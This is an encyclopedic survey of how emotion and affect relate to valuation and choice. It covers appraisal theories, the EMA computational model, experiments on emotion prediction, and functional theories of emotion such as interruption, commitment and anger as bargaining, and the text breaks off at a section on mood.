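# Emotion and affect in human valuation and choice

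## What emotion, affect and value mean, and how their connection is studied

Emotions are short episodes, usually about something in particular, in which a person's feelings, bodily state, outward expression, readiness to act and evaluation of an event all change together. Emotions such as fear, anger, joy and shame are a kind of affect, which includes every state that is good or bad to be in, such as moods, pleasures and pains. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience, economics and philosophy study how these states are involved in what people choose and care about. Some also ask whether a being without affect could value anything.

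For several decades of the twentieth century, psychologists tried to explain behavior without emotion. Behaviorists explained it by learned responses to stimuli, and the cognitive psychologists who followed them explained it by information processing. In *Emotion*, a handbook survey of the field, Niedenthal, Neta and Wood (2025) judge that both attempts fell short because a creature that only takes in and stores information has no reason to act on it. The study of emotion, called affective science, is now a large field, but it still has no agreed definition of emotion. Scherer (2005) noted in *What are emotions?* that a 1981 review already covered more than a hundred scientific definitions, and he thought that counting them had since become hopeless.

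### The parts of an emotion

Suppose a woman is driving on a wet road when a van pulls out of a side street. She brakes, and the car slides and stops just short of the van, all within about three seconds. Her fright is an emotion under Scherer's definition because five systems of her mind and body change together in response to her evaluation of the event as bearing on something that matters greatly to her.

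| Component | What it does | In the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Evaluates the event | The van is close, this is dangerous, there may just be time to stop |
| Bodily change | Regulates the body's resources | Her heart pounds and her palms sweat |
| Action tendency | Prepares and directs action | An urge to get clear of the van, by braking or by swerving |
| Expression | Communicates a reaction and an intention | A gasp and wide eyes, then a shout |
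| Feeling | Monitors the body and its dealings with its surroundings | What the fright is like for her |

Appraisal in this sense can be automatic and very fast, without any deliberation. Different appraisals of the same event bring different emotions. The driver is angry if she thinks the other driver was careless, but she is more likely to feel guilty if she herself had been reading a message on her phone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* uses this dependence on evaluation to distinguish emotions from reflexes such as the eye-blink. It gives the example of two people who lose their jobs, one furious and the other delighted.

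The same action tendency can lead to different movements. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) describes an imaginary Alice who freezes when she is afraid of falling, squashes a spider that scares her, drives faster when she fears missing a flight, and buys bonds when she fears a drop in share prices. Russell took this variety as a reason to doubt that "fear" names a single thing. Niedenthal and colleagues see it as the point of having emotions. A frightened person wants to escape a threat and may run, ride off on a scooter or put on a false mustache as a disguise, whereas a reflex doesn't allow a choice of means.

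Scherer distinguishes emotion from feeling, although everyday speech uses the two words interchangeably. He blames a century of confusion on William James, who asked in 1884 what an emotion is when, on Scherer's reading, he wanted to know what a feeling is. The five components of an emotion also do not always occur together. People often have an emotion without showing it, which is one reason Scherer's definition requires changes in "all or most" of the systems. His inclusion of appraisal is contested because many theorists treat thinking and emotion as separate systems that interact.

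### Mood, valence and arousal

The driver's fright has passed by the time she gets home, but she is in a tense mood all evening and snaps at her son over nothing. A mood can last for hours or days at low intensity, often with no clear object or cause, whereas an emotion lasts seconds or minutes and is about something.

Two dimensions describe both the fright and the mood. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. The fright is very unpleasant and highly activated. Gloom is also unpleasant but low in arousal, and the contentment of a warm bath is pleasant and calm. Russell calls the blend of the two dimensions core affect. He compares it to feeling warm or cold, because it is always there, people can notice it at will, and they can have it without knowing its cause. On his account, people cannot directly observe what changes their core affect,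 so they guess and can be wrong. For example, the driver's leftover agitation may turn into annoyance with her son because he happens to be in the room.

Decision researchers therefore distinguish integral emotions, which the decision arouses, from incidental ones, which a person carries over from something unrelated. The driver's fear of the junction is integral when it makes her wait for a larger gap in the traffic, but incidental if it makes her turn down a job offer that evening.

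Valence and arousal do not distinguish fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal, and researchers disagree about how many more dimensions they need. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies that used the same collection of emotional videos. One found 27 dimensions by asking viewers to pick among 34 named emotions and keeping every statistically reliable dimension, however little it added. The other found three by using ratings on 28 scales and keeping only the dimensions that explained much of the variation. Lin and colleagues, two of whom ran the study that found three, call both approaches defensible. Theorists still agree most on valence and arousal. This agreement is useful for studying choice because valence is the part of affect that most resembles a ranking of options.

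Whether a state must be felt to have valence is a separate question. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses "feelings" only for conscious experience and "affective states" for conditions that resemble human ones and that the animal may or may not experience. A state has functional valence if it plays the causal role of feeling good or bad, whether or not it is felt.

### Where the theorists start

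Most theorists accept that emotions have several components, but they differ over which one to build on. *Affectivism and the Emotional Elephant* (Dukes and Sander, 2024) matches five families of theory to the five components. Appraisal theorists start from the evaluation that sets an emotion off. Basic emotion theorists start from expression, above all in the face. Constructionists start from feeling, which people come to experience as fear or anger with the help of concepts they have learned. Motivational theorists start from action tendencies. Bodily theorists, in a tradition going back to James, start from the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, sweating and digestion.

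Dukes and Sander liken the five camps to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. The comparison is conciliatory but not quite neutral, since the two argue from the appraisal side and their own diagram has appraisal triggering the other four components. The camps also disagree about more than emphasis. Some constructionists hold that an animal without concepts of emotion has core affect but no emotions, while many basic emotion theorists hold that humans share several emotions with other mammals. They can't both be right about whether a frightened dog is having an emotion. Niedenthal and colleagues suggest instead that the camps are answering separate questions about how emotions evolved, how they develop in a lifetime, what mechanism produces them and what they do for the organism. That resolves some of the dispute, but not the disagreement over whether other animals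 have emotions.

### Three things called value

In economics and neuroscience, value is what an option is worth to the person choosing. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) gives the example of choosing between a piece of chocolate, which tastes better, and a salad, which is healthier. The chooser needs a common scale to compare them. Researchers infer each option's position on this scale, called its subjective value, from people's choices or ratings. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) adds that the scale has to show how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. The claim that people choose this way is empirical, and Sripada grants that it may fail in some areas of life. An agent could also follow fixed rules (if a van appears, brake), act from habit, or use a ranking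 that leaves out how much better one option is.

By a person's values, in the plural, psychologists mean lasting concerns, such as honesty, independence or a child's welfare, that guide choices across many situations. Brosch and Sander call them core values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted them into ten kinds, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. People in many cultures recognize all ten but rank them differently. According to the questionnaire notes of the European Social Survey (2023), such values are closely tied to affect, so people who prize independence become agitated when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.

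Philosophers also use the word "value" for what is in fact good, regardless of who wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* defines axiology as the study of which things are good and how good they are. A smoker can illustrate all three uses. On a given evening, a cigarette may be worth more to him than anything else available. He may also care for years about living to see his grandchildren as adults. Neither fact settles whether a long life is in fact better than a shorter one with more pleasure in it.

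### Three claims about emotion and choice

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims that need quite different support. One is that emotions influence choice, as when the driver takes a longer route for a month after her near miss. This doesn't establish whether the influence is good. If the longer route has more accidents, fear made her choice worse.

A bolder claim is that people need emotions to choose well. Testing it requires people whose emotions are missing or reduced, and a standard of good choice that is not defined in terms of emotion, such as money won or consistency with a person's own aims.

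The boldest claim is that valuing something partly consists in being emotionally open to it. This could be false even if people need emotions to choose well, just as short-sighted people need glasses to read although glasses are not part of what reading is. It could also be true even if people can choose well without emotion. An executor, for example, may skilfully carry out a stranger's will without caring about anything in it.

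*Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) sets out and amends the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's much-discussed version of the claim about valuing. For Scheffler, to value a thing for its own sake is to believe it good, be liable to a range of emotions about it, experience those emotions as fitting, and treat certain facts about it as reasons for action. Someone who values opera thinks it worthwhile, thrills to a finale, is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, finds both reactions fitting, and gives opera some weight in making plans. Kubala drops the requirement of belief. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but gets swept up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He suffers when Germany loses the final, and still denies that football is worth anything. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football anyway. The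 opposite case is more familiar, as when a reader judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no personal investment in them.

These cases separate valuing from belief but not emotion from motivation, because Rafael has both emotion and motivation and the indifferent reader has neither. The most important case for a being without affect would be a guardian who gives a child's welfare priority in every decision for twenty years and never feels anything about it. On Scheffler's account, the guardian does not value the child's welfare. A critic can reply that Scheffler describes how humans value things and wrongly treats this as a requirement for all valuing.

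Different claims about how affect relates to choice are easily confused. Niedenthal and colleagues imagine an organism without affect, which could perceive, remember and sort things but would not know what to attend to and, apart from reflexes, would have no motive to act. They use this thought experiment to support the claim that affect is necessary for every choice, not only for good ones. The strength of that claim depends largely on what "affect" means. If it covers any internal signal that marks options as better or worse, the claim is true almost by definition. But the same chapter defines affect as something experienced as good or bad, so the argument must also assume that no unfelt ranking could do the job. Sripada defines value by its role in selecting options and expects its links with pleasure and pain to be complex and says they may vary with context. Carruthers, in *On Valence*,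 describes an increasingly accepted view that valence itself is the common scale for intuitive decisions in humans and other animals, which would make ordinary choice wholly affective.

### Brain areas and kinds of evidence

Four brain areas recur in this research. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets. The amygdala, a small, almond-shaped cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, helps animals learn about threats and other things that matter to them. The insula is folded beneath the side of each hemisphere and contributes to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breathing and hunger. The striatum lies deep in the forebrain and helps people learn from reward. Brosch and Sander include all four in the network whose activity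 tracks the subjective value of options, so the areas that researchers associate with emotion and those they associate with valuation largely coincide. This overlap does not prove that emotion and valuation are the same process, since one area can have several functions.

In a correlational study by Brosch and colleagues, people in a brain scanner rated how important it was to them to do things like correct injustice, and how much they liked things like eating an apple. The liking task engaged the vmPFC and other parts of the usual value network. The importance task raised activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which often responds when people think about themselves, and in the upper part of the striatum. Lasting concerns and momentary worth may therefore depend on partly different brain regions, although the items in the two tasks also differed in how abstract they were. In 2013, Brosch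 and Sander knew of no other imaging study that linked core values to the medial prefrontal cortex.

A correlation of this kind shows which activity accompanies a judgment, but not whether the judgment would change without that activity. Lesion studies come closer to showing this, because they reveal what people can no longer do after losing a brain area. But the damage results from illness or accident, so researchers cannot choose its location, and it is seldom confined to one region. Manipulation studies give the strongest evidence about causes. In these, researchers deliberately change something, such as a person's mood or the activity of some neurons, and compare the result with a control condition, though in human volunteers the changes are usually mild and brief. All three methods provide evidence on whether emotions influence choice and whether people need them to choose well. None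 can settle alone whether emotion is part of valuing, because researchers must first decide what counts as valuing.

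## Appraisal theories and their computer models

The psychologist Magda Arnold argued in 1960 that an emotion starts with an appraisal of something as good or bad for oneself. Richard Lazarus, who studied stress, divided this appraisal into a judgment of what is at stake and a judgment of what one can do about it. Both judgments depend on a person's goals and beliefs as well as on the event, so on this theory a person must already care about something in order to feel an emotion. For example, a rise in the price of bread can worry only a person who already wants to eat or to feed someone.

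Lazarus had experimental evidence that interpretation affects emotional responses. Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues (1964) showed people a film of a painful genital-cutting rite and recorded their skin conductance. One soundtrack emphasized the boys' pain, while others denied that the rite did any harm or described it with an anthropologist's detachment. Viewers who heard about the pain sweated more, although everyone saw the same pictures. So changing how people interpret an event can change at least the bodily part of their emotional response, though this doesn't show that every emotion needs an interpretation.

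### Scherer's checks

In Scherer's component process model, appraisal is an ordered series of checks. A person first checks an event's relevance, including how novel it is and whether it bears on any goal. She then works out its implications, including what caused it, whether it helps or hinders her, and how urgent it is. Next she evaluates her coping potential, meaning whether anyone can control the event and how much power she herself has over it. Finally she checks how well it fits with her own norms and other people's. Scherer puts the checks in this order partly because thinking hard about an irrelevant event wastes effort, and partly because a person can't judge whether she can cope before she knows what she has to cope with. The series repeats as she learns more. For example, a man who is furious about a missing wallet may start again when he remembers leaving it on the bus.

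In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) applied this sequence to an unplanned event in their laboratory. They were filming actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through the window. One actor's eyebrows rose, her jaw dropped, and she backed away while raising an umbrella as if to hit the bird. Then she lowered the umbrella, covered her mouth and stepped forward, smiling, to help it. All this took 2.6 seconds. Her reactions fit Scherer's order well. Surprise corresponds to the check for relevance, fear to implications, raising the umbrella to coping potential, and concern for the bird to norms.

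Marsella and Gratch nevertheless think that the checks have no built-in order. In their view, all appraisals run at once and almost instantly, and the sequence arises because seeing the bird, inferring that it might attack, and stepping back take time. The video fits both explanations. They admit that a theorist who assumes several interacting processes can adjust them to match almost any time course.

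### Events, agents and objects

In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins sorted 22 types of emotion by what a person reacts to. People are pleased or displeased at events according to their goals, approve or disapprove of what agents do according to their standards, and like or dislike objects according to their tastes.

Suppose a man cuts down a tree that his neighbor loved. She is displeased at losing the shade, disapproves of what he did, and dislikes the look of the stump. In the scheme, her displeasure and disapproval combine to make anger. If she had cut the tree down herself by mistake, her displeasure would combine with disapproval of her own action to make remorse. The emotion also depends on whether the event has happened yet and whom it affects, so the prospect of a loss brings fear, and someone else's loss brings pity or gloating.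 Programmers adopted the scheme widely because it reads almost like a set of instructions. It does not explain how one emotion turns into another.

### EMA, step by step

Marsella and Gratch built EMA ("EMotion and Adaptation", after the title of a book by Lazarus) to supply that account. The program keeps a record of past events, the current situation and possible future events. It assigns each item a probability and a utility, and stores the causal links between items and possible actions. Whenever the record changes, EMA appraises every item that matters to the agent, directly or through its consequences, and uses fixed rules to give it an emotion label. The table applies some of these rules to a bookkeeper whose firm is cutting jobs.

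| Emotion | EMA's rule | The bookkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Undesirable and uncertain | She may lose her job |
| Sadness | Undesirable and certain | She has lost it |
| Anger | Undesirable, someone else's fault, and at least partly controllable | The director cut her job to protect his bonus, and she can appeal |
| Guilt | Undesirable for someone else, and one's own fault | Her accounting error cost a colleague his job |
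| Hope | Desirable and uncertain | Her appeal may succeed |

An early version of these rules followed the theory of Ortony, Clore and Collins. After comparing the program with people's reports, Marsella and Gratch added control to the rule for anger, which brought the rule closer to Lazarus's theory.

In its basic form, the model calculates an emotion's intensity by multiplying the outcome's utility by its probability and ignoring any minus sign. Suppose that, for the bookkeeper, losing her job has a utility of −80 on a scale from −100 to 100, and that she blames nobody.

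| Stage | Utility | Probability | Emotion and intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears a rumor of cuts | −80 | 0.3 | Fear, 24 |
| The firm announces cuts in her department | −80 | 0.7 | Fear, 56 |
| The letter arrives | −80 | 1 | Sadness, 80 |
| She decides that the job mattered less than she had thought | −50 | 1 | Sadness, 50 |
| She comes to see her severance pay as a chance to retrain | +30 | 1 | Joy, 30 |

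The last two rows are reappraisals, which EMA produces as ways of coping. When an agent has some control over a bad outcome, the program gives priority to planning or acting. When control is low, it changes the record, lowering the utility of what the agent has lost or raising the utility of a good side effect. Before the letter came, it could have lowered the probability of dismissal, which Marsella and Gratch call wishful thinking. The bookkeeper ends up with both sadness and joy, and if both are in focus, EMA responds to the stronger one. The program also adds up the current emotions of each kind into a mood and uses it to adjust the intensity of each appraisal, so a gloomy agent attends to its losses.

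EMA computes its emotions from utilities that someone entered beforehand, so its preferences exist before any emotion does. If human emotions arise in the same way, they cannot be the original source of everything a person cares about. They can still change what the person cares about later, as when the bookkeeper comes to care less about the job.

Marsella and Gratch also used EMA to simulate the pigeon incident. At first the bird is too close to hit, so the simulated actor has little control and EMA produces fear. The fear makes her back away, which happens to put the bird within range of the umbrella. This gives her more control, and her fear turns into anger. When the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair, EMA produces anger again, whereas the real woman seemed to show concern. Marsella and Gratch attribute the error to EMA's lack of a rule for fear on another person's behalf.

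That gap could have gone unnoticed in an informal theory. A working program shows that the parts of appraisal theory are consistent and yield predictions specific enough to test. But it does not show that people do the same calculation, because a different calculation could produce the same results. Marsella and Gratch also entered the delays between an action and its effects by hand, and they call the simulated actor's beliefs their best guess at what the real actor believed.

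### Testing the formula

Programmers have used several formulas for an emotion's intensity. Some add utility and probability instead of multiplying them, and others make intensity depend on how much the probability has just changed. *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, 2009) compared the formulas using Battleship, a board game in which players try to sink each other's hidden ships. Each participant could gain or lose up to $10. The opponent was the researchers' accomplice, who watched the participant's board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses. At the start, middle and end of the game, participants rated how likely they were to win, how much winning mattered to them, and how much hope, fear, joy and sadness they felt.

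Multiplication worked best in the 101 games analyzed. It accounted for 93% of the variation in hope, 92% in fear, 83% in sadness and 80% in joy. Addition did nearly as well for joy, at 77%, but accounted for only 30% of the variation in fear. The formula that used changes in probability did worse than guessing the average.

These percentages somewhat overstate the theory's success. They describe the averages of four groups of players at five stages of the game, not individual people, and the researchers adjusted the formula's exponents to fit. Sadness grew with roughly the cube of the probability of losing, so players facing a 70% chance of defeat felt about a third as sad as those facing certain defeat, whereas EMA's rules would give no sadness at 70%. Two of the researchers had also built EMA, one of only two programs they judged consistent with the results. In earlier experiments with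 one-shot gambles, unexpected wins elated people more, so the formula that failed in Battleship may suit other situations. Gratch and colleagues suggest that a slowly unfolding game has no obvious starting point from which to measure a change.

To apply the Battleship result to a job loss, appraisal theorists must also assume that two situations with the same appraisals are emotionally equivalent, whatever else differs between them. *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* compares this to the assumption in decision theory that two options with the same expected utility are equivalent. Framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same option is described as a gain or as a loss, count against both assumptions.

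### Inferring what other people feel

People constantly predict one another's emotions, and they seem to use something like appraisal theory to do it. In *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, Saxe and Houlihan (2018) argue that a face alone is ambiguous, and that observers infer a specific emotion by working out how a person interprets an event given her goals and beliefs.

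Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman modeled a simple case in which observers judged how someone would feel after a lottery. Three quantities predicted the observers' judgments of eight emotions well: the amount won, the difference between that amount and the expected prize, and the absolute size of that difference. Someone who wins $60 when the expected prize was $40 has a difference of +$20, and should seem happier than someone who wins $60 when the expected prize was $90.

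Lottery players make no decisions, though. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) point out that the lottery model predicts the same emotion for everyone with the same result. They instead studied *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants, here Arthur and Bella, secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never pays less than splitting, yet real contestants split about half the time.

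The model first reasons backwards from Arthur's choice to his motives. It assumes that he tends to pick the option with the higher expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is

a × (money won, compared with what he expected) − b × (how far he ends up ahead of Bella) − c × (how far he ends up behind her).

The weights a, b and c stand for how much he cares about each thing, and a logarithm shrinks large sums. Further terms represent what he wants the audience to think of his motives. The model then applies Bayes's rule. In a simplified version, suppose that half of contestants are fair-minded and split 80% of the time, while the other half are greedy and split 20% of the time. An observer who sees Arthur split should now think it 80% likely that he is fair-minded.

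The model then calculates how much utility Arthur got, how this differs from what he expected, and what he would have got if he or Bella had chosen differently. The researchers fitted functions that turn these quantities into ratings of 20 emotions. When Arthur splits and Bella steals, for example, observers expect him to feel disappointment, envy and contempt.

The fitted model matched observers' ratings, and its predictions changed as their ratings did when they learned a little about a particular player. Money alone could not account for the ratings, because inferred concerns about fairness and reputation contributed to nearly every emotion. Removing the part of the model that infers motives left it unable to account for guilt, and removing the social appraisals left it unable to account for embarrassment or envy.

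The observers read about invented games, and nobody measured what a cheated contestant felt. Houlihan and colleagues state that they modeled people's everyday theory of emotion and did not test whether it is true. Their success is a problem for appraisal research. If ordinary people already believe that blame leads to anger, they may report the two together on a questionnaire because they expect them to go together.

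### Do appraisals cause emotions?

Most of the evidence consists of such questionnaires. In *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, a meta-analysis, Yeo and Ong (2024) pooled the statistical results of 251 reports. The participants include students worried about mathematics, nurses under stress and dissatisfied customers. Many researchers had written their own scales, so Yeo and Ong had to reduce the overlapping measures to 24 appraisals. They left out another 420 reports that didn't give enough statistics.

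Houlihan and colleagues cite a large study in which a simple classifier used ratings of 25 appraisals to guess which of 14 emotions people had reported for each of 6,000 real-life events. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Appraisals evidently carry a lot of information about emotions, but the classifier still got almost half of the events wrong.

People often report their appraisals long after the event, when they may be constructing a plausible story. Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, reduced this problem by asking 33 people to record their current appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks. The pairings that Lazarus's theory predicts, such as anger with a sense of being wronged, still stood out from the others. However, prompt reports don't settle whether the appraisal or the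 emotion came first. A person who is already angry for another reason may look for someone to blame.

Theorists also disagree about whether appraisal causes emotion, as Marsella and Gratch hold, or is one of its components, as Scherer holds. The difference matters less than it may seem, since one component can trigger the others. A more serious challenge to the causal view, which Marsella and Gratch also mention, is that people may sometimes notice a bodily reaction first and then produce an appraisal to justify it. The 1964 film study is better evidence against this than questionnaires are, because the researchers changed viewers' interpretation of the film and the bodily response followed.

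Robert Zajonc raised a different objection to the theory in 1980. He and William Kunst-Wilson had briefly flashed irregular shapes at people, then asked them to choose between old and new shapes. People tended to prefer the old ones, although they could not tell which they had seen before. Zajonc concluded that "preferences need no inferences", meaning that liking can arise without any prior thought about the thing liked. Lazarus replied that appraisal can be fast and unconscious, and that a slight preference for a shape is hardly an emotion.

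Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "cognition". If any process that sorts good from bad counts as appraisal, Lazarus's claim holds but has little content. If appraisal has to involve goals and beliefs, Zajonc's results with shapes are an exception, though only for affect in the broad sense. EMA's makers accept some of this. They use its mood component as a stand-in for bodily processes they do not know how to model, and they mention findings that sad music can make a hill look steeper.

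Guilt and anger are harder to explain without appraisal, because they seem to include a view about who is responsible. Yet survivors of accidents often feel guilty while insisting that they did nothing wrong. An appraisal theorist can answer that the survivors blame themselves without acknowledging it. That may be true, but no case could count against the theory unless there is a way to detect the hidden appraisal apart from the guilt.

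## Arguments about what emotions are for

Appraisal theories describe how an emotion starts, but they don't explain why a creature that could use its beliefs and preferences to calculate the best option should have emotions at all. Several theorists argue that emotions exist to solve problems that calculation alone handles badly.

### Interruption

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave an early version of this argument in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He assumed that the mind, like the computers of his day, can attend to only a few things at once. It works on a goal until it succeeds, gets a good enough result, or runs out of time or ideas, while other goals wait in a queue. Simon thought such a mind could serve many goals without emotion, as long as none of them was urgent.

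The queue fails when a goal has a deadline. A man whose curtains catch fire while he is writing a letter can't finish the letter first. The mind therefore needs a process that monitors for urgent needs in the background and can interrupt the current task. Simon identified much of emotional behavior with this interruption. Its triggers are sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as severe hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety.

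Simon's theory predicts that emotion will fade as a situation becomes familiar. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk calmly. Simon relied on everyday examples like this rather than experiments. He made no definite prediction about social life, because people learn to notice more of each other's signals but also to anticipate them. He also conceded that the theory probably doesn't explain why music moves people. Another problem is that a doorbell interrupts someone writing a letter but usually causes no emotion, so interruption may be an effect of emotion rather than its defining feature.

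### Coordination

After an interruption stops the current task, the mind still has to organize a response to the emergency. Tooby and Cosmides (2008) argue in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* that organizing this response is the main function of emotion. On their view, the mind contains many specialized programs that can conflict. For example, nobody can sleep and run from a lion at the same time. They describe an emotion as a program that controls the others, switching some on and others off to suit a kind of situation that human ancestors faced repeatedly.

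Their main example is the fear of a person alone at night who suspects that something is stalking her. She hears rustles she would normally ignore and needs less evidence than usual to treat a noise as a threat. Her hunger disappears, and blood leaves her digestive tract. She wonders where her child is and remembers a tree she once climbed.

This last change makes sense when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Suppose a shortcut under a tree saves her 1 unit of effort, a leopard attack would do her 1,000 units of harm, and there is a 2% chance of a leopard in the tree. Her expected loss from taking the shortcut is 20 units, so she should walk around the tree even though it is 98% likely to be safe. A careful calculation gives the same answer as fear, but fear works quickly and doesn't require anyone to learn from experience how often leopards attack.

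An inherited response can also be out of date. Tooby and Cosmides think that sexual jealousy prepares people for violence because violence often drove off rivals in the past, although it now tends to lead to prison. So even if they are right about what emotions are for, following an emotion today may be a bad choice. Researchers have separate evidence for several of the changes Tooby and Cosmides list, such as the effects of fear on digestion and learning, but that evidence doesn't establish that a single program produces all of them.

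### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. A general who burns the bridges behind his army convinces the enemy that he won't retreat. Robert Frank extended this idea to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), Frank held that anger makes people punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so, and that guilt stops people from cheating when it would benefit them.

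Suppose a builder owes a plumber $500. If she sued him, she would win the $500, but suing would cost her $700 in fees and lost work. He would have to pay the $500 plus $300 in his own fees.

| What happens | Plumber | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| He pays | +$500 | −$500 |
| He refuses and she lets it go | $0 | $0 |
| He refuses and she sues | −$200 | −$800 |

Once the builder has refused to pay, suing would only make the plumber poorer, so if she cares only about money, she won't sue. The builder can work this out and will keep the $500. But if he knows she would be furious enough to sue at any cost, his cheapest option is to pay. She then gets the $500 because of her temper, without having to sue.

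She loses this advantage if he can't tell what she is like. He will pay only if he thinks a lawsuit is more than 62.5% likely, since 62.5% of $800 is $500. If he mistakes her for a calm person, she will sue and lose $200. Guilt raises the same issue for promises. An owner can safely leave the till with a manager who would feel terrible about stealing, but only if the owner can recognize such people.

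Frank's argument therefore depends on whether others can predict anger and whether angry people carry out their threats. Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. They showed observers images of people who had received low offers, and concluded that faces give a credible signal of who will reject a low offer.

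Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe a related experiment of their own in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, with a pot of one dollar. Before each offer, the proposer received a written demand and a short video of an actress looking either angry or neutral. When the demand was 70% of the pot, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When it was half, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference. The evidence on promises is weaker. In an experiment where pairs could cooperate or cheat, players who smiled more cooperated more, but their smiles did not reliably persuade their partners to cooperate.

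Other critics question the game theory itself. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that Frank has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", a policy people follow when they keep agreements with others who will keep theirs, even if breaking one would benefit them more. They consider the existing criticism of that idea devastating. A purely self-interested person who adopts the policy still has a reason to abandon it when tempted.

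One solution is to count the emotion among the payoffs. If the furious plumber would rather lose $200 than let the builder win, then she prefers to sue. This leaves unexplained why people have preferences that cost them money. *Credible Threats* (2025), a working paper in economics, takes a similar approach. Earlier models assumed that people would carry out their threats, but this one derives their willingness from anger and frustration.

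### Bargaining

The plumber is angry about money, but people also get angry about what an offense reveals. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) argues that anger evolved to make other people treat the angry person better. In the paper's recalibration theory, everyone has a "welfare tradeoff ratio" toward each person they know, which is the least they must gain per unit of harm to be willing to harm that person. Someone with a ratio of 1/2 toward a neighbor would do him 2 units of harm to gain 1 unit of benefit, but would not do him 9 units of harm to gain 4, because 4/9 is less than 1/2.

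A harmful act puts an upper limit on the offender's ratio, the weight he gives your welfare relative to his own. If a colleague knowingly makes you lose 10 so that he can gain 1, his ratio toward you is at most 0.1. You get angry when the ratio looks lower than you think you deserve, and your anger pushes him to raise it by threatening harm or the loss of your help. The theory explains why a sincere apology often ends anger without compensation, since the apology signals that the ratio has gone up.

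It also predicts that people will be less angry at an offender who gained a lot. Equity theory, which attributes anger to unfair outcomes, predicts the opposite. Sell and colleagues asked people in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey to imagine that someone they knew pushed ahead of them at a pay phone to save a winning lottery ticket, causing them to miss their bus. In all five countries, people were angrier if the ticket was worth $5 than if it was worth $1,000, or similar local sums. The difference ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to 1.15 in the United States. In another story, a prankster put a slug or a cockroach in the participant's lunch, and people were angrier if he had known whose lunch it was.

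The researchers also tested the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Shuar women imagined that a visitor had taken their cooking pot without asking. They were less angry if she had used it to make a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation than if the drink was for her husband. Shuar men imagined that a visitor had taken their chainsaw, and their anger did not differ significantly depending on whether he had used it to cut firewood or to clear a road to get home. Sell and colleagues suggest they had underestimated how much firewood matters to the Shuar, but they call this explanation speculative.

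In further experiments, people chose how to defend themselves against someone's anger. They preferred to say that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot, or that they hadn't known who would suffer. Other participants imagined being the victims and said the same statements would make them less angry.

These results fit the theory well, but all the offenses were imaginary. As with the observers of *Golden Balls*, the answers may reflect people's beliefs about anger rather than anger itself. People may also think that saving $1,000 is a better excuse than saving $5, regardless of what anger evolved to do.

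*Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarizes a study of American students in which stronger men and more attractive women were more prone to anger. The theory predicts this because such people can threaten more harm or withhold more benefits. But they may simply have learned that getting angry works for them.

### Rewards and learning

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) gives emotion a role in everyday learning as well as in conflicts and emergencies. He defines emotions as states that arise when rewards or punishers arrive, end or fail to appear. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will avoid or escape. A prize brings happiness, an approaching bus brings fear, and the end of pain brings relief. When an expected reward doesn't come, a person feels angry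 if she can do something about it and sad if she can't.

On this theory, learning has two stages. A child first learns that a certain van means ice cream, so the sight of the van becomes exciting. The emotion makes the goal attractive but doesn't determine how she reaches it. She then learns a way to get the ice cream, such as saving her pocket money or asking her grandfather.

Rolls thinks that emotion becomes much weaker once an action turns into a habit. Researchers can test whether an animal is acting from habit by letting it eat its fill. An animal that was acting for the food stops at once, while one that was acting from habit carries on. Rolls excludes habits from his definition of emotion, along with automatic responses such as freezing, which Tooby and Cosmides treat as part of fear.

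Rolls's definition of emotion, like the broadest definition of affect, guarantees that goal-directed choice involves it.

### Mood as a running estimate

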